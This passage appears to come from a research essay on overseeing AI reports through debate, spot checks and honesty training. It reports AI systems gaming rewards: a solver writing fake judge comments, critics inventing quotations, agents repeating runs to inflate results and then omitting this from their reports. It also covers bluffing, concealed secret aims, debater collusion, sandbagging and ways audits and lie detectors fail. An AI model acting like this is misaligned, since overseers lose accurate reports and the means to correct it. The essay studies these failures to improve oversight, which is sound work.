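The proof replaces the randomised judge with a majority vote among 12(2k + n) deterministic judges, then has the debaters cross-examine the vote. In a debate of polynomial length, the added term is itself proportional to log n. Randomness might reduce the number of bits the judge reads by a constant factor, but for PSPACE/poly problems that depend on the whole input, that number remains proportional to log n.

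An older result seems to contradict this, but it counts bits differently. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) generalises probabilistically checkable proofs to debates. It shows that a judge who tosses on the order of log n coins can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it is. Only the bits read from the debate are counted, and the judge reads the input for free. In the log, the input consists of expert verdicts, so a free input would mean that someone had already judged a million entries.

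### What the opponent replaces

A lone reporter has no opponent to point out the false label, so random checks have to find it. The table compares the two methods when an agent hides a single violation. Its figures for bits read include the 21 bits of the count.

| Arrangement | Bits read | Entries judged | Chance of exposing the lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random path through the subtotals | 441 | 1 | About 1 in a million |
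| 104,858 random labels | 104,879 | 104,858 | 10% |
| An opponent who notices half of all false labels | At most 47 | At most 1 | 50% |
| An opponent who notices every false label | At most 47 | At most 1 | 100% |

If Bob notices the false label half the time, a fine of twice Alice's gain is enough to deter her, whereas a random path requires a fine of more than a million times her gain.

The work moves to Bob, who has to judge the whole log himself. At one second per entry, that takes about 12 days of computing, which a hundred copies could finish in three hours. Debate query complexity doesn't include this computing, but it may be worthwhile if expert time is the scarce resource.

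Some questions can be checked without a second AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a single AI that reports the result of a computation based on many human judgements. If changing at most a fraction ε of those judgements never changes the result, the overseer needs to check only about 1/ε judgements, provided the AI can't break the cryptography that fixes its answers. Suppose an agent labels every entry in the log and claims that at most 5% are violations, when the true share is 10%. At least 5% of its labels must then be false, and 60 random checks will find a false label with probability 95%.

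The exact count has no such slack, because one changed verdict changes it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-reporter method can work efficiently for every computation of this kind, because of fragile results like the count. They have a method for fragile results that needs only one check, but it requires the verdicts to follow a simple algebraic formula, which expert judgements about a log are unlikely to do.

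### Can the opponent find the error?

Everything in the table's last two rows depends on Bob's ability to spot errors. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model that misreads the rule, both will mistake the same 40 violations for permitted actions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much a critic's ability matters. Weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, either after the solver alone had defended its answer or after a critic had also responded. The critic raised the judge's score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. It made no measurable difference for the other two.

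The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the pattern is what we would expect from cross-examination, where Bob helps only by pointing to something the judge can check. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

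Sometimes both sides know that an argument contains a mistake and neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her ten claims must be false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in trials of debate.

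*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier task. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until a human judges the last one. If Alice bets in the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate is. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the error either, so she will probably pick a true claim. Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1, and by about 0.01 after the next division, so she can't earn much.

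The protocol needs arguments that survive small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, for example, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs every one of q subclaims to be true has ρ = q. (The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.)

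An honest Alice with a stable argument of d levels can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to zero. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest minimum is 1/4,096, so the guaranteed gap between honest and dishonest rewards is small, as it was in rational proofs. The computation Bob needs also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. For ten subclaims, that is a factor of about a billion. If Alice knows only fragile arguments, she loses even when she is right.

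### Coins for an opponent who can't locate the lie

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same kind of argument with a simpler protocol, in which Bob tosses coins. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about just one could make the claim false, and his chance of finding it might be as low as 1 in 50. Bob may then object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

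If Alice defends each chosen subclaim in the same way through d levels, a human ends up judging a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Following these rules is a dominant strategy for an honest debater on either side, and the guarantee holds for every question. The guarantee for the version with estimates holds only on average over many questions, and Bob may need a different strategy for each Alice.

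With ρ = 4 and five levels, each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie. About 3,070 runs, with one human judgement each, are therefore enough to expose it with 95% probability. If each claim were split into 99 subclaims at every level, the full argument would contain about 9.5 billion statements at the bottom. An older protocol needs only one human judgement, but the debaters have to work through all of those statements first.

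Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. If the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers to expose a lie in such an argument. For the exact count, one false label can change the conclusion, so ρ is 2^20. If Bob can't locate the error, he has to choose at random, which is the same one-in-a-million check that the overseer could have made alone. Random choice would add almost nothing if he could locate it.

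These figures assume that the human's answers are correct. If the human is wrong about a random 1% of statements, an honest Alice will lose about 31 of the 3,070 runs, and a dishonest Alice may lose only about three more. Telling them apart would take more than 100,000 runs. With a single level, the problem nearly disappears because a dishonest Alice loses at least a quarter of the runs.

### Judges who make mistakes

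Wrong verdicts do further harm during training, when the debaters are still learning what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through debate with ordinary online learning, in which a system predicts an answer and is then shown the right one. In ordinary online learning, k false corrections lead to only slightly more than k extra mistakes. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts, and on some problems where it would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, it makes on the order of d · k when k verdicts are wrong. Ignoring constants, a judge who errs 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong 10% of the time when d is 10. This is a worst case, and the effect may be smaller on typical problems.

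Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect.

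Debate can still help people who start out wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Even after debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

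Debate had mixed results for AI judges in the same project. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In earlier trials, according to Carro and colleagues, debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

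In both human experiments, people evaluated whole arguments. In cross-examination, a judge has to check only one step, so these results may understate how well people would judge it.

### Do trained opponents keep each other honest?

The most direct evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

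Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers.

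But when the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate through length alone, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded only for successful attacks. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and claimed errors that didn't exist. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

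*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares opponents directly with random selection in a smaller experiment, where a weak classifier judges an image from only four of its 36 cells. When one agent proposed an answer and chose the cells to support it, its answers became less accurate the harder it searched for cells that would persuade the judge. In debate, where a second agent chose half of the cells, accuracy held steady, and at full search strength it was 4.8% to 22.9% higher than with one agent. But debate never did more than 2.9% better than an agent that relied on the judge's verdicts over random cells. The judge had trained only on random cells, which probably favoured random selection. When the judge trained on the agents' choices instead, debate was about as effective as a single agent.

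Alice and Bob may share an aim even when their rewards are opposed. If both want to hide a violation for some reason outside the game, Bob can accept her list and take the lower reward. Copies of the same model might do this without communicating, since each can predict what the other will choose. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, but the critic kept bluffing. An aim acquired in training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

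An overseer could test Bob by planting false labels in randomly chosen logs and checking whether he reports them. This works only if he can't tell planted errors from real ones. The overseer could also judge random entries in logs that Bob has accepted, but the chance of catching an error would then be the same as with a lone reporter.

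## Do current AI systems respond to these incentives?

The theory so far assumes a reporter that works out which report has the highest expected payoff and then gives it. During reinforcement learning, a language model instead answers many prompts, receives a reward for each answer, and becomes more likely to give answers like the well-rewarded ones. A payment rule can therefore shape the model's reports only through rewards the model receives, unless the model can also act on a description of the rule or carry over behaviour from other training.

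### Does training follow the average reward?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to say whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" also had to supply an input on which the function failed, and a program checked it. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward with no check, so on a faulty function it was a bluff that always paid. If a bluff pays b, a confirmed bug pays r, and the model's inputs expose the bug with probability p, honesty pays more on average when

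p · r > b.

One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

Training mostly followed this rule. The experiments covered seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. When honesty had the higher average reward, no run ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Models generally ended up bluffing when honesty had the lower average reward, unless they started close to the threshold and their evidence improved quickly enough.

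Just above the threshold, however, the code models bluffed almost every time before they recovered. Half of the functions were correct, and rewarding the models for saying so also made them more likely to bluff. When the average reward for honesty was three times that for bluffing, two code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct functions buggy.

In some runs, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check on honest answers with a lottery that had the same average reward at the start of training. Slightly below the threshold on one set of logic puzzles, all four models trained with the check recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. With the check, a model could increase its reward by finding better evidence, but the lottery's average reward did not depend on the quality of the evidence. Dobzinski and Ron's random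 payments avoid this problem because their average is correct for every possible report, not only for those a model gives at the start.

The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a group of n answers, the expected push towards honesty is

(n − 1) · h · (1 − h) · (average reward for honesty − average reward for bluffing),

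where h is the model's current chance of answering honestly. The last factor is the one that matters in the theory. The others mean that a model that is already dishonest learns slowly. At h = 1% the push is about 25 times weaker than at h = 50%, and at h = 0 it disappears, because the group contains no honest answer to reinforce.

### A reward for honesty alone

OpenAI's confession training removes the reward for lying rather than outweighing it with a fine. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. A system message asks the model for a confession, and a separate reward model scores how complete and accurate it is. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a coding test keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

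The gain from lying in the spot-check formula is then zero, so any chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice. The model also has no incentive to break a rule just to report it, because training credits the extra reward only to the confession, not to the behaviour it describes.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and inventing facts. On average across the tests, the model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all answers, it doesn't measure how often the model confesses after misbehaving. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it failed to confess in more than a fifth of those.

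Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became clearly more likely to say that it had broken a specific instruction instead of saying it was unsure. The apparent exception was a test that told the model a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Full confessions in that test became rarer after training, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

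These results don't establish that training made the model more honest. A model can write better confessions by being more thorough, and if it wasn't hiding anything before training, there was no dishonesty to remove. OpenAI found that almost all the remaining failures came from real confusion, which fits this reading. A stronger test would train a model that already lies in its confessions and measure whether it stops. It would also compare the separate confession output with an ordinary follow-up question to check whether the format matters.

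Lying does not increase the model's training reward, but a model with aims of its own could still have a reason to hide things once overseers use confessions to reject its answers or to train away the behaviour it confesses to.

### How long does it take to learn from rare checks?

OpenAI's reward model scores each confession in full, but an overseer of the log can judge only a few entries per report. A model that learns only from rewards can't learn from a penalty unless it receives that penalty.

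Suppose a lie gains the agent g, the overseer catches it once in m reports, and the fine is 2mg. The expected fine is 2g, so lying loses g on average. But the reward for a single lie has a standard deviation of about 2g√m. After N lies, the average reward has a standard error of

2g√(m/N),

which is still as large as the average loss when N = 4m. A larger fine increases the noise as well as the loss. If the fine is c·m·g, the number of lies needed is m·(c/(c − 1))², which never falls below m.

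Counting fines leads to the same conclusion. The chance that N lies bring no fine is about e^(−N/m). After m/10 lies, there is a 90% chance that the agent has only gained from lying. That chance falls to 5% after about 3m lies.

For the log of 2^20 actions, the average wait for the first fine is as follows:

| Violations hidden in each report | Entries judged per report | Reports until the first fine | Entries judged by then | Expert time |
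| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 17,500 hours |
| 1 | 100 | about 10,500 | 1,048,576 | 17,500 hours |
| 340 | 1 | 3,084 | 3,084 | 51 hours |
| 340 | 100 | about 31 | about 3,100 | 52 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 105 | 105 | 1.7 hours |

Judging fewer entries per report saves bits on each report but hardly changes the work needed to catch one lie. If the agent hides a single violation in each report, the overseer has to judge about as many entries as a whole log contains before it first fines the agent. The training run therefore gets longer, and the overseer saves time overall only if the agent stays honest for long enough afterwards.

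This estimate is probably too low. A single fine is unlikely to change a model's behaviour, and every uncaught lie makes the next one more likely, so the model may be lying every time before it receives its first fine. If all eight answers in a GRPO group contain the same lie and one is fined, training pushes that answer down and the other seven up by the same total amount, so there is no net push towards honesty.

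Rescaling the rewards makes things worse because it limits the effect of large fines. Standard GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of its group. If one of eight answers receives an enormous fine, its rescaled score is about −2.6, and increasing the fine barely changes it. An uncaught lie in a group that is half honest scores about +1. If the overseer catches one lie in a thousand, training will therefore favour lying, however large the fine. Bottman and Oblomkov left this division out of their experiments and note that it moves the threshold for honesty.

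### Can the overseer simply announce the rule?

Models do respond to incentives they have only read about. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, they changed their stated confidence when the payoffs changed, with no further training. An agent that understood the odds of being checked and the penalty for lying could decide not to lie before it had ever been penalised. Explaining the odds and the penalty would take a paragraph, instead of the million reports the agent might need to learn them from experience.

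But announcing an audit may do little by itself. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave an agent 193 command-line tasks with answers such as counts and lists of files. The agent succeeded on 38.9% of the tasks when they announced an audit but showed it no results, and on 39.9% without the announcement (p = 0.87). Success rose to 51.8% when they showed the agent a confidence score for each step, calculated by a second model.

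This experiment measured whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it reported on them honestly. The announcement carried no fine, and an agent that was already doing its best had no obvious way to improve. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about whether announced audits deter lies.

If an agent's behaviour changes, the audit's content may not be the reason. On a second set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that confidence scores raised success from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%. An overseer who announces a 1% chance of a check should therefore try announcing other probabilities too. If the agent follows the rule, it should lie much less often once the expected fine exceeds the gain from lying, not simply whenever the instructions mention an audit.

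An agent can also knowingly do something misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical runs, some of which scored higher by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their results. This suggests that explaining a rule to a model won't always be enough to make it comply, although the test didn't involve announced fines.

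### Does honesty carry over from easy cases?

Developers can avoid the long wait for fines by training the agent on cases where they already know the truth. If they plant violations in a practice log, for instance, a program can check every label and penalise every lie without human review. This works only if the agent is equally honest about real logs.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found an example of honesty carrying over from training to different tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. They then gave the model tasks with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline or passing on the user's location.

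The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The fine-tuned model still carried out its secret instructions as often as before.

This is better evidence of increased honesty than the confession results, because the original model did lie. But the secret aims came from the prompt, so admitting them meant disobeying an instruction, and the fine-tuning also made the model less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Aims that a model acquires in training might be harder to uncover, especially if the model can't put them into words.

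Training on easy cases seems to help only if the model would otherwise lie about them. The original GPT-4.1 already reported correctly on its factual answers 99% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained it on the admissions without also training it to give wrong answers, most of the benefit disappeared and it revealed no details of its secret aims. Training an agent on practice logs that it already labels honestly may therefore achieve very little.

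Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original recipe, which teaches a model to make mistakes, on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right. The fine-tuned model got 43% of them wrong. When they trained on the model's own mistakes instead, it got only 11% wrong, but its honesty carried over much less well. When a prompt told this version to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, it confessed to wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than to right ones, compared with 48 points for a model trained on wrong answers it would never have given by itself.

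It is unclear why training a model to admit its mistakes doesn't teach it to stop lying. The model may believe those mistakes, but Chaurasia and colleagues found that training on mistakes it seldom made worked no better than training on those it made most of the time. One way to avoid the extra errors is to leave the original model unchanged and question a fine-tuned copy about the original's transcripts. Li and colleagues found that the copy still did far better than the original, although a cover story could mislead it.

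Other studies also find that honesty carries over, though not completely. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, an Anthropic study, reports that general honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report covert misbehaviour that the agents had been told to commit, and found that the habit extended to misbehaviour the agents chose themselves.

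Some evidence also suggests that dishonest models still have the correct information. In the Anthropic study, models could often recognise their own lies when asked separately. Bottman and Oblomkov found that after a model had learned to bluff on some of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from its internal activity. Honesty training may therefore only need to change what such models disclose.

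Training can suppress admissions as well as encourage them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Before any training against confession, the models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour in about 9% of tests, and those trained on documents did so in about 51%. Training that rewarded evasive replies and penalised admissions reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

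An AI investigator then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools had a second AI write many varied prompts for unusual ways of querying the model:

| What the investigator could use besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
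| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

One model praised work enthusiastically only when the user was from Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. But these tools worked mainly on models trained on documents. Most of the gains disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession.

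It is uncertain how far these results apply to real deception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that researchers often can't verify that models trained to lie in experiments believe the opposite of what they say. Some of these models may believe the false statement, or may repeat it without believing or disbelieving it. Admissions and denials from such models are weaker evidence of what a model would do if it knew the truth and wanted to hide it.

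### When the grader is wrong

All of this training depends on a grader to decide which reports are honest, and the grader can make mistakes. In the letter-writing task, Barak and colleagues deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it with false word counts. Although the same judge graded the confessions, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

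Barak and colleagues explain this by noting that even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than that, which is likely when they are easy to verify.

The comparison can also favour lying. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle act of sabotage one time in 100, but would misunderstand a true explanation of it one time in 20. A denial then succeeds 99% of the time and an admission only 95%. When checks are rare, even a small error rate can favour lying. If an overseer judges one random entry of the log, a report that hides one violation has a 99.9999% chance of being accepted. If the overseer also wrongly rejects one honest report in a thousand because it admits something, the agent does better to hide the violation.

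OpenAI doesn't need to establish whether the model broke an instruction before its judge scores a confession, so it can add confessions to ordinary training tasks. This makes the method easy to expand, but it also rewards the model for convincing the judge.

Li and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on hard questions that it always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to call these answers false removed most of the improvement in its honesty about secret aims, while training it to stand by the answers it believed restored much of that improvement. An overseer who penalises an agent for 40 violations it sincerely thinks are permitted might therefore teach it to guess the overseer's verdicts instead of reporting its own, even if the overseer's verdicts are correct. It would be safer to explain the rule first, and to reward honesty only on entries that the agent can judge correctly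 when nothing is at stake.

Automatic lie detectors could check far more reports than a person could, but a model may learn to evade them. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) finds that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, and that honesty is more likely if the detector catches most lies and the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Anthropic researchers also point out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

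In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's report mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out, according to Owen and Bye. Both reports described the models' methods at length, although the methods contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models drew on. The reports weren't directly untrue, so an overseer who checked random sentences might have found nothing wrong.

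If the agent had to report how many runs it carried out, this omission would become a false statement, which a program could check against the log. But overseers can require such a line only for tricks they have thought of. Barak and colleagues see the same weakness in confessions, since a model might honestly answer every question on the form without mentioning a problem that nobody knew to ask about.
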